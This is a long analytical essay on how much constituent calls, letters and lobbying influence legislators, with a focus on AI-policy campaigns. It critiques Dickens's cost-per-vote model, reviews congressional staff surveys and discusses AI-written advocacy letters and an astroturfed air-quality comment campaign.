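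Other evidence counts against the electoral explanation. Matsusaka (2025) compared legislators' votes on particular laws with their own constituents' votes on the same laws in state referendums. The results mostly supported the theory that legislators represent their voters when voters have elected people who think like them, and gave little support to theories based on the wish for re-election. In Michigan, the calls had no detectably larger effect on legislators from close races, who should be the most sensitive to an electoral threat, although that test was weak. If Matsusaka is right, a few dozen callers are appealing to an incentive that has little influence on ordinary votes, though they might still matter on an unusual one.

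The lobbyists' failure to change positions fits both explanations, because a fact sheet about college grants contains no information about voters and no threat. It is better evidence against the idea that any well-prepared contact can change a legislator's position. Policy information can at least get attention. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. Compared with a message that only introduced the organisation, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, both in relative terms. According to an article reposted by The Living Library, engagement meant clicking on the material or signing up for or attending a webinar, which does not show whether an office supports any AI bill.

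The most useful experiment would compare lobbyists with constituents on the same bill. Camp and colleagues describe one, by Yan (2020), which was probably an unpublished manuscript, since they cite no journal for it. Calls from an interest group's staff did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. This suggests that it matters who is calling, but it doesn't show why, because constituents supply both information and electoral pressure. To separate the two, a campaign could send a district poll to a random half of the legislators it targets, then randomly choose half of each group to receive constituents' calls. If calls still won votes among legislators who had already seen the poll, their effect would have to come from something more than showing which side the district was on.

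## An estimate of how many messages it takes to change a vote in Congress

Nobody has measured how many messages it takes to change the outcome of a vote in Congress. *Writing Your Representatives* (Dickens 2025) estimates about 2.2 million, based on the New Hampshire and Michigan experiments and congressional voting records. Michael Dickens, who researches and donates to groups working on AI risk, wrote the post for people deciding whether to contact legislators about AI safety, animal welfare or global poverty. He concludes that such campaigns are very cost-effective, but he believes this only weakly to moderately because none of the evidence is strong.

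### How the model works

The model starts with the effect of one message on one legislator. The two experiments imply about 0.55 points of support per call in Michigan (12 points ÷ 22 calls) and almost 7 points per email in New Hampshire (20 points ÷ 3 emails). Dickens used smaller effects to be conservative.

He then used records from Congress to estimate how often a small shift in votes would have changed the result. Few results would have changed, because one extra percentage point of support matters only if a bill would otherwise have failed by less than a point.

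Together these give the chance that one message changes an outcome:

chance per message = (points of support gained per message ÷ number of legislators) × chance that one point changes the outcome

With invented but plausible inputs, a message that raises one legislator's support by 0.3 points raises average support in a 148-member legislature by about 0.002 points. If each full point of average support changes 3% of outcomes, one message has about a 1 in 16,000 chance of changing the result. The post's summary of the formula multiplies by the number of legislators instead of dividing. This is presumably an error in the write-up, because the published results are plausible only with division.

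Dickens scaled the state estimate up by population to apply it to Congress. He then doubled the number of messages because issues in Congress are more salient and its members probably get more messages per resident and more lobbying of other kinds.

### The results

| | Michigan legislature | US Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per changed outcome, median | 17,000 | 2.2 million |
| 90% interval | 6,200 to 130,000 | 810,000 to 17 million |
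| Messages per changed outcome, mean | 15,000 | 1.9 million |
| Cost per changed outcome, median | $440,000 | $58 million |
| 90% interval | $31,000 to $3.8 million | $4 million to $500 million |
| Cost per changed outcome, mean | $130,000 | $17 million |

Dividing $58 million by 2.2 million messages gives about $26 per message. This is the value of the volunteer's time, not campaign spending. Dickens estimates that signing a form letter takes about two minutes and writing a personal one about 20, so $26 for a personal letter works out to almost $80 an hour. The rate is high because he assumed that the writers resemble his readers, who tend to earn and donate more than average. At $20 an hour, the $58 million would fall to about $15 million.

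The costs are also based on people writing their own letters, but the New Hampshire emails used for one of the effect sizes were probably form messages. If form messages work as well as the model assumes, the median cost falls to about $6 million. Dickens does not know whether the time saved by using form messages makes up for their weaker effect.

The means are lower than the medians because Dickens averaged a campaign's chances of success rather than the message counts. Suppose a changed outcome is equally likely to take 1 million messages or 10 million. A campaign of 10,000 messages then has either a 1% or a 0.1% chance of success. The average is 0.55%, or one changed outcome per 1.8 million messages, whereas averaging the two message counts would give 5.5 million. Averaging the chances is the right way to calculate an expected benefit, but it means that greater uncertainty can make a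 campaign look better. Dickens finds this perverse, so he also gives medians.

He also uses the mean to estimate that 19,000 messages have a 1% chance of changing the outcome of a vote in Congress (19,000 ÷ 1.9 million). Using the median gives 0.9%. Spread evenly, 19,000 messages are about 35 for each member of Congress, but getting that many would still take a big campaign. If 3.7% of recipients respond, as in Hahrie Han's pledge experiment, a group would have to email about 510,000 people.

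Dickens warns against extending the sum to 1.9 million messages and expecting to win. The model is for campaigns of normal size.

### The step from Michigan to Congress

The United States has about 34 times Michigan's population. Doubling that and multiplying by 17,000 gives about 1.2 million messages, but the published median is almost twice as high. The post's median estimate for California, $3.1 million, is also almost twice what scaling by population would give. Both figures would make sense if Dickens had scaled up from a state of 5 or 6 million people, roughly halfway between New Hampshire and Michigan in population, but the post does not explain the gap.

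A factor of two matters little in an estimate this rough. The bigger problem is that the interval for Congress is no wider than the one for Michigan. In each, the top is 21 times the bottom, so Dickens seems to have converted one into the other with a fixed multiplier, as if there were no doubt about how much harder Congress is to influence. No experiment has tested that conversion, and the doubling is a guess. If the right multiplier were 20 instead of 2, the median would be 22 million messages, which is outside his 90% interval.

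To support scaling by population, he notes that Michigan has about seven times as many people as New Hampshire and that its legislators received about seven times as many messages. But those figures reflect how many messages the campaigns sent, not how many it takes to change a legislator's vote. Also, a Michigan representative has about 30 times as many constituents as one in New Hampshire, not seven times as many.

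### Changing one assumption at a time

The model multiplies its inputs, so halving any one of them doubles the number of messages. The table shows how much some simple changes move the median for Congress, with the cost kept at $26 per message.

| Change | Messages per changed outcome | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 million | $58 million |
| Messages have half the assumed effect | 4.4 million | $116 million |
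| Opponents cancel three-quarters of the effect | 8.8 million | $232 million |
| The campaign knows the vote will be close | 350,000 to 700,000 | $9 million to $18 million |
| The bill has a one-in-ten chance of a floor vote | 22 million | $580 million |

The Michigan data are compatible with a true effect of 3 points as well as 12, and if it were 3, each call would be a quarter as effective. Dickens may already have allowed for some of this uncertainty by using smaller effects. He also lists the number of calls in Michigan as 22, but that was the lowest of the three targets, which averaged 40. Dividing the effect by 40 calls instead of 22 would raise the median estimate for Congress to 4 million messages.

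Diminishing returns make small campaigns a better use of time than the headline figure suggests, and very large ones a worse use. In the model, 22 calls to each of Michigan's 148 legislators, or 3,256 calls, have about a 19% chance of changing an outcome. The equivalent campaign in Congress would be about 420,000 messages, almost 800 per member. If calls beyond the first 22 per legislator had no effect in Michigan, those 420,000 messages would still have a 19% chance, but the next 1.8 million would add nothing. If five calls per legislator would have worked as well as 22, fewer than 100,000 messages would be enough for the same 19% chance.

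**Opposing campaigns.** Apart from the doubling for Congress, Dickens's model makes no allowance for opposing messages, though research on professional lobbying suggests that opposition matters. *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang 2016) examined all federal energy legislation in the 2007–08 Congress and found that lobbying spending had a very small effect on whether a policy became law. It changed the probability by an average of 0.05 percentage points, partly because competing interests cancelled each other out, according to Kang's slides, *Lobbying for Power*. In Dickens's model, 950 messages would have the same effect. That is hard to believe, so the model is probably too optimistic about contested bills.

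Effort spent opposing a bill may also have more effect than effort spent supporting one. emLab, an environmental research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, estimates that lobbying by all sides lowered the Waxman–Markey climate bill's chance of passing by 13 percentage points, because lobbying against it was more effective. If constituent contact works the same way, a campaign to stop Congress from overriding state AI laws has an advantage over a campaign to pass the AI Kill Switch Act.

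The number of messages needed depends on how close the vote is. The published Michigan result implies that each extra point of support has about a 1.6% chance of changing the outcome if Dickens used the full 12-point effect, or about 3% if he used half of it. If a campaign has a good count of likely votes and expects support to land between 45% and 55%, with every value equally likely, that chance rises to 10%. The number of messages needed then falls to between 350,000 and 700,000. On a bill that will pass by 100 votes, no realistic number of messages will change the outcome.

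Voting records contain only the bills that reached a vote. *Informational Lobbying* (Lerner 2020) searched the reports that lobbyists filed for 2018 and found several thousand bills, 99% of which never got a floor vote. A campaign that writes before a vote is scheduled will usually have no vote to change. Its messages might help the bill get one, for example by winning cosponsors, but the model does not include that effect. Even if the messages change a House vote, the bill must still pass the Senate, where it usually takes 60 votes to end debate, and normally needs the president's signature to become law.

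Timing is the only item on this list that a campaign can control. Under the model, a group has more effect if it saves most of its callers for a vote that is scheduled and close, but if it waits too long, members may have already committed themselves.

### Whether inside lobbying is cheaper

Dickens's post has had little public criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the only comment is an automated summary. Lerner's earlier model of inside lobbying got more. Lerner assumed that lobbying Congress for a policy costs between $20,000 and $10 million and raises its chance of adoption by between 0 and 5 percentage points, each with 95% confidence, and he allowed a 2.5% chance that lobbying backfires. The midpoints are about $450,000 (on a logarithmic scale) and 2.5 points, which imply about $18 million per policy changed. The comparable median for messages is $58 million. Averaging the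 chances, as Dickens did for his means, gives about $5 million for lobbying and $17 million for messages.

Lobbying looks about three times cheaper either way, but the estimates are too uncertain for the difference to mean much. Dickens's interval for the cost in Congress runs from $4 million to $500 million, and Lerner's inputs are his own guesses. Lerner advised against taking any number for lobbying's effectiveness from the published research, in which he found almost no null results. Four experiments with null results have since appeared, though they tested only one or two briefings.

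In a comment on Lerner's post, Stephen Clare of the charity adviser Founders Pledge questioned the bell curve around a 2.5-point effect. He suggested that some policies may be nearly impossible to pass and others achievable for a known sum, in which case few are near the average. The same objection applies to messages, because an average over all votes in Congress is a poor guide to any particular AI bill. A campaign that can tell which bills are winnable should do much better than the average.

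The two models also differ in that Lerner estimated the chance that a policy becomes law, while Dickens estimated the chance of changing a vote that is going to happen anyway. Lobbyists can work on a bill long before the vote. Lerner cites reports that lobbyists for Genentech and Citigroup supplied wording that legislators copied into bills, and constituents who phone an office cannot easily do that. But lobbying often depends on having the right allies. In one study he reviewed, universities gained about $5 in federal grants for each extra dollar of lobbying, but only if their own legislators sat on the appropriations committees.

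Dickens does not claim that messages are the best political tool. One person who had worked on both message campaigns and lobbying told him that lobbying was better under certain conditions. He would still pay $58 million for a federal version of SB 53 or the RAISE Act, the California and New York laws on AI developers. He thinks $30 million would do more good spent on such a law than on additional AI alignment research, but he says the choice isn't obvious and made no comparable estimate for the research.

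In November 2025 Dickens decided to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (Dickens 2025) explains that the group's letter-writing campaigns might be its most important work. Volunteers give their time for free, so a donor needs to know how many extra messages each dollar of organising produces, but Dickens gives no figure for that. If $40,000 led to 19,000 extra messages, it would buy a 1% chance of changing an outcome. That works out to $4 million per outcome, slightly less than lobbying costs in Lerner's model. If it led to 1,900, the cost would be $40 million per outcome, and lobbying would be cheaper.

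## What congressional staff say about volume and expertise

Dickens had to treat messages as interchangeable to count them, but the staff who read them say they are not. In the Congressional Management Foundation's *Communicating with Congress* (2011), 46% of staff said a constituent's visit would have a lot of influence on an undecided member of Congress, while 1% said the same of form emails. Staff have obvious reasons to say they listen to voters, so it matters how the surveys worded the question and whether other evidence supports the answers.

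### How staff rank the forms of contact

The Foundation surveyed 260 staff in late 2010, 72% of them in the House. It asked the 194 who were senior managers or handled mail to suppose that their member had "not already arrived at a firm decision on an issue" and to rate how much influence each form of contact might have. *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (Fitch, Goldschmidt and Cooper, 2017) reports answers to the same question from about 190 staff in 2015. The Foundation's 2023 survey did not repeat the question, so the 2015 ranking is the latest.

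| Form of contact | "A lot" of influence, 2010 | "A lot" or "some", 2010 | "A lot" or "some", 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit from a constituent | 46% | 97% | 94% |
| Contact from someone who represents other constituents | 36% | 96% | 94% |
| Personalised letter | 20% | 90% | 88% |
| Personalised email | 19% | 88% | 92% |
| Phone call | 14% | 86% | 84% |
| Visit from a lobbyist | 8% | 82% | 83% |
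| Form email | 1% | 51% | 56% |

Advocates can draw very different conclusions from this table, depending on whether they count "some" influence or only "a lot". Phone calls and lobbyists' visits are about level if "some" counts. Constituents' visits are far ahead of lobbyists' visits if only "a lot" counts, by 54% to 7% in 2015 according to slides the Congressional Management Foundation made for a wildlife group's lobby day. Phone calls, which most AI action alerts ask for, are only slightly ahead of lobbyists' visits on either measure.

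The question also leaves out most of what a campaign would want to know. It gives no quantities, so a staffer rating form emails might be picturing five or five thousand. It covers only undecided members, which excludes many votes on which the parties have taken sides. It is limited to decisions for or against a bill, though a lobbyist may be trying to change a paragraph of it. A lobbyist's visit is a poor measure of expertise, and the survey had no category for a computer scientist who comes to explain how a model works.

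The Foundation also has a stake in the answers. It trains members of advocacy groups and sells the groups a subscription programme, and the trade body for association executives helped pay for the 2017 report. A finding that trained citizens have great untapped power is convenient for an organisation that trains them, though that is no reason to think the Foundation misreported anything.

### Two letters, 20 letters or 200

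*Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes 2018) comes closer to testing volume. It includes a survey experiment with chiefs of staff and legislative directors, who usually turn what an office hears into advice for the member. The survey received 101 responses from 91 offices in August 2016, a response rate of 9.6%. Each respondent imagined that their office had received letters about a pending bill. The researchers randomly varied the number of letters (2, 20 or 200), whether the wording was similar or different, and whether the writers were ordinary constituents, members of a citizens' group or employees of a large local company.

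Going from two letters to 20 made staff much more likely to say they would mention them to the member, by 0.92 points on a four-point scale. Going from 20 to 200 added another 0.44 points, a borderline statistically significant increase. Staff's rating of how much the letters would matter in their advice rose by 0.55 points between two letters and 20, but by only 0.15 between 20 and 200, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

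Similar wording lowered the same rating by 0.46 points. If these effects add up, 20 form letters would rate only 0.09 points higher than two differently worded letters (0.55 − 0.46), and 200 form letters would rate lower than 20 personal ones. The exact figures are unreliable because only about a third of the 101 respondents saw each number of letters. But the levelling off after 20 letters resembles the Michigan experiment, where 65 calls had no more effect than 22. Neither study tested thousands of messages, and enough calls to jam the phones might have a different effect.

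Staff also thought that letters from a large company's employees were more representative of the constituency than letters from ordinary constituents. Companies increasingly ask their workers to write to Congress about bills that affect the firm, and an AI developer or data-centre operator could do the same.

### What an informed constituent knows

Staff who ask for informed messages mostly want information about the district. In the 2015 survey, 91% said it was helpful for a message to explain a bill's effect on the district or state, and 9% said messages frequently did so. For a personal story related to the bill, the figures were 79% and 18%. Staff were much less interested in policy papers from constituents. Only about a third of the House chiefs of staff surveyed in 2012 said the material constituent groups leave after meetings was helpful. Fitch and colleagues attribute this partly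 to long, dense briefs, which staff would rather get from professional lobbyists.

This is a problem for a campaign about catastrophic risk from AI. A food bank manager can say how many local families a budget cut would affect, but human extinction would affect every district equally, so living in one gives a caller no special knowledge of it. Some constituents do have relevant local knowledge. A hospital's security engineer, for example, can describe what an AI system could reach if it broke into the hospital's network. A script that gives every caller the same two-sentence reason leaves out such details.

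Training constituents can help. In 2015 and 2016, the Foundation and Feeding America, a network of food banks, gave 44 food bank representatives more than 40 hours of instruction each before they met congressional staff. Of the 60 staff who answered a survey afterwards, 97% called their visitors very prepared, while 12% of staff said the same of the typical constituent. About 90% considered the visitor a trustworthy source on issues affecting the food bank, but nobody checked whether the meetings changed any votes. The gap between 97% and 12% overstates the effect of the training, because people who run food banks would presumably have known more than the typical visitor without it.

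### Whose views reach the office

Even an office that read every word of its mail would get a skewed sample of district opinion. Graduates write more often than other constituents. In Neblo's 2025 survey, more than 40% of people who had not contacted their representative thought members did not care about their concerns, so the mail also comes disproportionately from people who expect to be heard.

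Party further skews which constituents an office hears from. *Preaching to the Choir* (Broockman and Ryan, 2016) found that people prefer to contact politicians of their own party. In the 17 states that then had one Democratic and one Republican senator, people said they were more willing to contact their own party's senator, even about a non-ideological problem such as a missing government payment. Those were answers to hypothetical questions, but two field experiments by an interest group found the same preference in practice. People were more likely to sign a petition addressed to their own party's senator, and more likely to try to call that senator's office.

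Broockman and Ryan then compared House districts where a party had narrowly won with districts where it had narrowly lost. The winner of such a close race is nearly random, so residents of the two groups of districts should otherwise be similar. People whose party had narrowly lost were less likely to say they had contacted their representative.

Democrats therefore make up a smaller share of the people who contact a Republican office than of the people who live in its district, and the same is true of Republicans and Democratic offices. A group whose supporters lean toward one party can't assume that those in the other party's districts will call as readily as the rest. For a bill that needs votes from both parties, such as the AI Kill Switch Act, the group may have to recruit callers from the member's own party or work harder to persuade its supporters in those districts to call.

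### What staff get wrong about their constituents

More than 80% of the senior staff in the 2016 survey said constituents' opinions or communications were extremely or very important to their advice. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues asked them to guess what share of their constituents supported each of five policies, then compared the guesses with estimates from large opinion surveys. The guesses were poor. 91% of staff underestimated support for background checks for gun sales. Every Democratic staffer underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, and nearly every Republican staffer overestimated it.

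Close elections did not seem to make staff better at judging constituents' opinions. Republican staff who expected their boss to win by two points were still off by about 43 points on background checks. Experience in Congress made no difference either. Staff tended to assume that constituents shared their own views, and those who relied more on business and conservative groups than on unions and environmental groups made bigger errors. This last finding is only a correlation, since an office may choose which groups to rely on based on what it already believes.

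These offices received plenty of mail. In follow-up interviews, staff said that advice on how to vote often included tallies of messages for and against a bill. Counting mail is evidently a bad way to measure district opinion, but contact may still help a campaign. If senior staff have only a vague and biased idea of what constituents think, callers may be able to change it, whether or not their views are typical of the district.

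The political scientist Kristina Miler asked more than 80 House members and senior staff which groups in their districts had a stake in particular issues. They named fewer than a third of the relevant groups. How often a group had contacted the office was the most consistent predictor of whether they named it. If doctors called about once a month and hospital administrators never did, the legislator was three times as likely to think of doctors when considering the district's interest in health policy.

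Miler also found that members were far more likely to take part in committee hearings on behalf of the groups they had in mind. This is a smaller effect than changing a vote, but a more plausible one for a small, steady number of calls. The evidence is observational, and groups that call every month tend to be organised in other ways, with money and lobbyists, which may explain some of the apparent effect of calling.

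### Constituents who disagree

A message that reaches an office may still have little effect if the reader disagrees with it. Butler and Dynes found that officials think less of letter writers they disagree with, which suggests that calls work best on legislators who are already sympathetic or have no view.

Bergan and two colleagues tested whether local elected officials, such as city council members, judge constituents more favourably when their emails show knowledge of an issue. The officials read an email for or against raising the minimum wage. When they disagreed with it, they rated the writer lower on all five qualities in the survey: understanding of the issue, sincerity, strength of opinion, how well the writer represented the community, and whether the email was the writer's own or a form message. In one version the writer claimed to have read a lot about the topic, and in another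 the writer summarised and cited a study. Citing the study made officials more likely to think the writer understood the issue, and worked better than claiming to have read about it, without lowering their ratings of the writer's other qualities.

A citation can make a constituent look competent, but that is a weaker effect than getting an official to agree. The study measured city council members' impressions, not their votes, and unlike members of Congress, they don't have legislative staff to filter their email. Still, adding a source takes a letter writer almost no effort, and Bergan found no advice to do so in the guides he checked from groups including the Sierra Club and the Christian Coalition.

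In a survey of congressional staff, Alexander Furnas, Timothy LaPira and colleagues similarly found that a constituent's opinion was more likely to be acted on if the constituent cited research from a think tank the legislator favoured. For an AI campaign, a citation that persuades a Democratic office may therefore do little in a Republican one. The finding also favours letters over calls, because a thirty-second call leaves little time to describe a study.

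### Why AI might be different

A staffer advising on a minimum wage bill knows roughly what it would do, and phone calls help show who cares about it. Before a staffer can advise on the AI Kill Switch Act, someone has to work out which models it covers, whether a developer can shut down a system whose copies run in other companies' data centres, and what else would stop working if the system were shut down. One engineer might be able to help with these questions, but thirty callers reading the same script cannot.

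Congress is badly placed to answer such questions by itself. From 1974, its Office of Technology Assessment gave members independent analysis of subjects from acid rain to polygraph tests, until Republicans under House Speaker Newt Gingrich closed it in 1995. Max Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, argues for rebuilding it. (He writes for the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, and is not the Moran who sponsored the kill switch bill.) He notes that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, or about 360 lobbyists. Staff who need a technical answer quickly can easily get one from a company.

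Staff describe the same shortage, though with signs of improvement. *State of the Congress 2024* (Goldschmidt, 2024) reports a late-2023 survey of senior staff. The share who were very satisfied with their access to nonpartisan policy expertise inside the legislative branch had risen by 20 percentage points since 2022. But 81% said the demands of the job overwhelmed them at least some of the time. One Senate legislative director complained that overloaded staff turned to private organisations with conflicts of interest for work their offices lacked the resources to do. Only 138 of about 2,700 invited staff took part, and those with grievances may have been more likely to respond.

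If technical help is scarce in congressional offices, a group that supplies it should have an advantage that no number of calls can match. For example, a constituent's call script can't provide the kind of legal analysis that reached Senator Marsha Blackburn during the 2025 fight over state AI laws.

Busy congressional staff probably won't read an analysis of AI until they have decided that the issue deserves their time, and constituent messages help persuade them that it does. Staff told Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues that their weekly planning meetings with the member cover the issues constituents have raised most. Offices hear almost nothing from constituents on most bills, so even a modest number of calls could make AI stand out.

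A single letter can sometimes be enough to prompt action. One legislative director recalled a letter from a constituent worried about a change in federal law. The letter didn't supply expertise, but it led the office to assign a staffer to look into the change. The staffer found that people around the country disliked it, and the member introduced a bill to reverse it.

Callers can't control whom the office then consults. Senior staff said in the interviews that when they have questions about a proposal, they routinely phone companies, trade associations and advocacy groups they already trust. If constituents get an office interested in AI and the only AI expert it knows works for a developer, the calls may lead to a meeting with that developer. A campaign can reduce this risk by having a specialist ready to brief the office in the same week.

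In a House office, legislative correspondents draft the replies to constituents, while legislative assistants research policy and advise the member, according to *How Congressional Offices Process Constituent Communication*. In the 2015 survey, 79% of staff said that groups should do more to get to know the legislative assistant who covers their issue. Constituents rarely reach that assistant by calling, but they might by asking for a meeting.

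### How far to believe the staff

Survey respondents tend to give answers that make them look good, and saying that constituents matter most is among the most flattering answers a congressional aide can give. Some of the surveys contain hints of this bias. In 2016, only 21% of Republican senior staff said that information from party leaders was extremely or very important to their advice, which is surprising given how reliably members vote with their party. Members could already agree with their leaders, but the staff may also have preferred not to describe their boss as a follower.

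In the survey by Furnas, LaPira and colleagues, about 70% of staff said they would accept or probably accept a constituent's request for a meeting, with no sign that they would favour donors or lobbyists. But in Kalla and Broockman's field experiment, senior officials made themselves far more available to visitors described as donors. These results could both be true if offices agree to see nearly everyone and then decide which visitors meet the chief of staff, since a survey about accepting meetings would not measure that second decision.

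The rankings of forms of contact leave out donors. Fitch and colleagues say this is partly because ethics rules keep official work separate from campaigning, and because members seldom mention donations in policy meetings. But donations might influence members even when nobody discusses them. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues tried to measure this indirectly by asking staff how many items on a list had given them a new perspective on a policy, without asking which ones. Half the staff saw four items, such as talking to a business or a union. The other half saw a fifth, talking to a group that had given money to their member's campaign. The first half counted 2.84 items on average and the second 3.30, which implies that talking to a donor group had given about 45% of staff a new perspective on a policy.

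That estimate is very rough, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from below zero to nearly 100%. A staffer who learned something from a donor's lobbyist might also have learned it without the donation. The result is a reason to doubt that staff are fully open about money in surveys, but it can't show how much influence money has.

The same researchers did find some support for what staff say about themselves. They asked staff which considerations other offices had raised when trying to win over the staffer's own member, reasoning that people trying to persuade an office will use whatever works on it. The answers broadly matched what staff said was important to them.

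Bias should also distort aides' low rating of lobbyists more than their low rating of form messages, which makes the rating of form messages more believable. Aides have a motive to rank voters above lobbyists, but no obvious motive to rank a personal letter above a form email, since both come from voters. They were willing to criticize form emails. In the 2010 survey, 53% agreed that most campaigns of identical messages are sent without the constituent's knowledge or approval, and only 35% agreed that advocacy campaigns are good for democracy.

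Lobbyists credit their influence to long relationships, but they sell their services, so their claims deserve as much skepticism as the staff's. Not all lobbyists dismiss constituents. Dan Danner, who led the small-business lobby in Washington, said on retiring that the growth of grassroots advocacy was one of the biggest changes he had seen, because it put "a real face on complicated issues".

The null results from lobbyists' briefings fit the staff's account slightly better, though they are a weak test of the influence of long relationships. Both accounts may be true, because lobbyists can shape what goes into a bill long before a vote, while the surveys asked staff what might sway a member who hasn't decided how to vote. A technology company that pays for lobbyists and also asks its employees to write to Congress is probably acting on both.

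## AI-written letters to legislators

Congressional staff give personalised letters more weight than form messages, partly because they take effort to write. Someone who spends 20 minutes on a letter about the AI Kill Switch Act presumably cares more about it than someone who clicks on a template. A language model can now write a similar letter in seconds. If an office receives 50 differently worded emails about the bill, staff can no longer tell from the wording whether 50 people wrote them or one person had a chatbot write them all.

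### Kreps and Kriner's experiment

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, tested whether legislators could tell AI-written emails from ones written by students. In 2020 they sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, as they explain in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Each email took a left-wing or right-wing position on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing or taxes. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, wrote the rest after the researchers trained it on 12 student letters, one for each side of each issue.

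Legislators answered 17.3% of the students' emails and 15.4% of GPT-3's (Blackwood, 2023, *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails*). If each group made up half of the emails, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 1 to 3 percentage points, so the difference is probably real but small. Reply rates were almost identical on gun control and health. GPT-3's rate was slightly higher on education, though that could be chance, and about 4 points lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

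Kreps and Kriner treated a reply as a sign that the office found the email credible. In The Hill's *Lawmakers struggle to recognize AI-generated emails, study finds*, Kreps said that legislators have little time and won't answer what they can tell is spam. But a legislator may also reply out of doubt. One GPT-3 email came from a "Rebecca Johnson" who claimed to be a single father, and Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* quotes a legislator who wrote back to ask whether Rebecca was really the sender's name. The experiment counted that question as a reply, and it did not measure whether any email changed a legislator's vote or opinion.

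The comparison is also limited because the human letters weren't from constituents either. Cornell students wrote them for legislators all over the country. Some legislators told the researchers afterwards that they look for local details, and that in a small district they can spot a fake by the name alone. Letters from real constituents might therefore have drawn more replies than either the AI-written or the student-written letters. Kreps and Kriner expect members of Congress to find such clues harder to use, because they represent far more people.

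### What has changed since GPT-3

GPT-3 is several generations out of date. A current model would rarely make the Rebecca Johnson mistake, so repeating the experiment with one would probably show a smaller gap, or none.

AI has also been used for lobbying tasks other than writing letters. In *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, Nay (2023) had an OpenAI model read bill summaries, decide which bills affected a given company and draft letters to their sponsors. The model judged relevance correctly 75.1% of the time, compared with 70.9% for always answering "not relevant". Its first letter for a drug company endorsed a bill to negotiate drug prices. The POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that helps legislatures adopt technology, reports in its newsletter Keeping Pace that lobbyists and advocacy groups now use AI agents to contact constituents and track legislation.

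Real constituents now write with AI too, which is the bigger change. Hollie Wickens, a caseworker for a Labour MP in Britain, told The Guardian that AI plays some part in half the emails her office receives. She says this began in 2024, according to Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026), and finds the emails denser and harder to understand. In an office like hers, AI-written text is poor evidence that the sender is fake.

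AI detectors have improved, but their value is limited because they can only suggest who chose the words. A constituent who asked a chatbot for help and a consultant who used that constituent's name without permission could send the same email. In 2023 Kreps and Kriner cited accuracy rates close to 90%. Pangram, a commercial detector, now advertises one false positive in 24,000 texts, according to *AI-written speeches are taking over politics*, an Economist analysis in Hindustan Times. At that rate, an office with 2,000 messages a week would wrongly flag one about every 12 weeks.

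### Twenty thousand comments about gas heaters

Astroturfing, which makes an organised or paid campaign look like spontaneous public opinion, is older than language models. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. One campaign for repeal produced more than 8 million comments, and a college student opposed to repeal used a script to produce 7 million. Kreps and Kriner point out that these efforts were easy to detect, because only 6% of the 21.7 million comments were unique and seven texts accounted for 38% of them.

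The effect of a 2025 campaign in Southern California is harder to judge. The South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution across much of greater Los Angeles, was considering rules with fees starting at $100 on new gas furnaces and $50 on new gas water heaters. It estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. The district's board usually receives a handful of comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing this one. On 6 June the board rejected the rules 7 to 5.

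The Los Angeles Times found from public records that the emails came through CiviClick, a company that sells what it calls AI-powered grassroots advocacy (*AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, Government Technology). Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had taken credit for the campaign in a sponsored article, but he did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for it.

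The volume made the district suspicious. According to Planning Magazine, its staff examined language patterns and metadata, then contacted about 175 of the senders to ask whether they had written. Of the five who answered, two said they had sent a comment and three said they knew nothing about it.

Five answers are too few to show how many of the comments were fake. Even if the five were a random sample, three denials would mean the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and people who had never heard of the email had more reason to respond. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had approached more than half a million people, which implies a response rate of about 4%. That is close to the 3.7% in Hahrie Han's pledge experiment, so willing supporters could have produced most of the comments. AI's role is also unclear. CiviClick advertises AI help with writing custom letters,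 but the district never concluded that AI had written the comments.

Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. Two changed votes would have reversed the result. But Klink said that almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules, and the US attorney in Los Angeles had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. The emails may have decided the vote, or they may have given members a public justification for voting the way they already wanted to.

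The Los Angeles Times published its findings months after the vote. The district has since been revising its comment process, and one option is to check whether a human is submitting each comment. In February 2026, campaigners asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate. CleanTechnica's *Advocates call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to investigate AI* (2026) reports similar allegations about CiviClick's work in North Carolina, where its emails supported a gas pipeline expansion.

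AI safety groups also use drafting tools. Real people use the Center for AI Safety's tool and agree to each email, but the varied wording can make an organised campaign look more spontaneous than identical form messages would. Supporters can avoid that impression by mentioning that the group suggested they write.

### How congressional offices use AI on their mail

Congressional staff have also started using chatbots, both to sort constituent mail and to write speeches and amendments, according to *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Both chambers allow Microsoft's Copilot, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for official work, and the House also allows Claude. The House bought 6,000 Copilot licences in 2025, and staff were using about half of them by August 2026. A trainer interviewed in AEI's *Can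 Congress use AI* said many staffers had still never logged on to ChatGPT.

House guidance lets staff use a chatbot to draft replies to constituents but forbids them to enter sensitive material, including constituents' personal information. Staff who follow the rule have to remove names and addresses before asking a chatbot to sort the mail, so they need another way to check that the senders live in the district. Many probably don't follow it. A former senior Republican aide said of his office, "We just had a free-for-all." Most of those the Post interviewed did not know the rules, and nobody could name a case in which either chamber had disciplined someone for breaking them.

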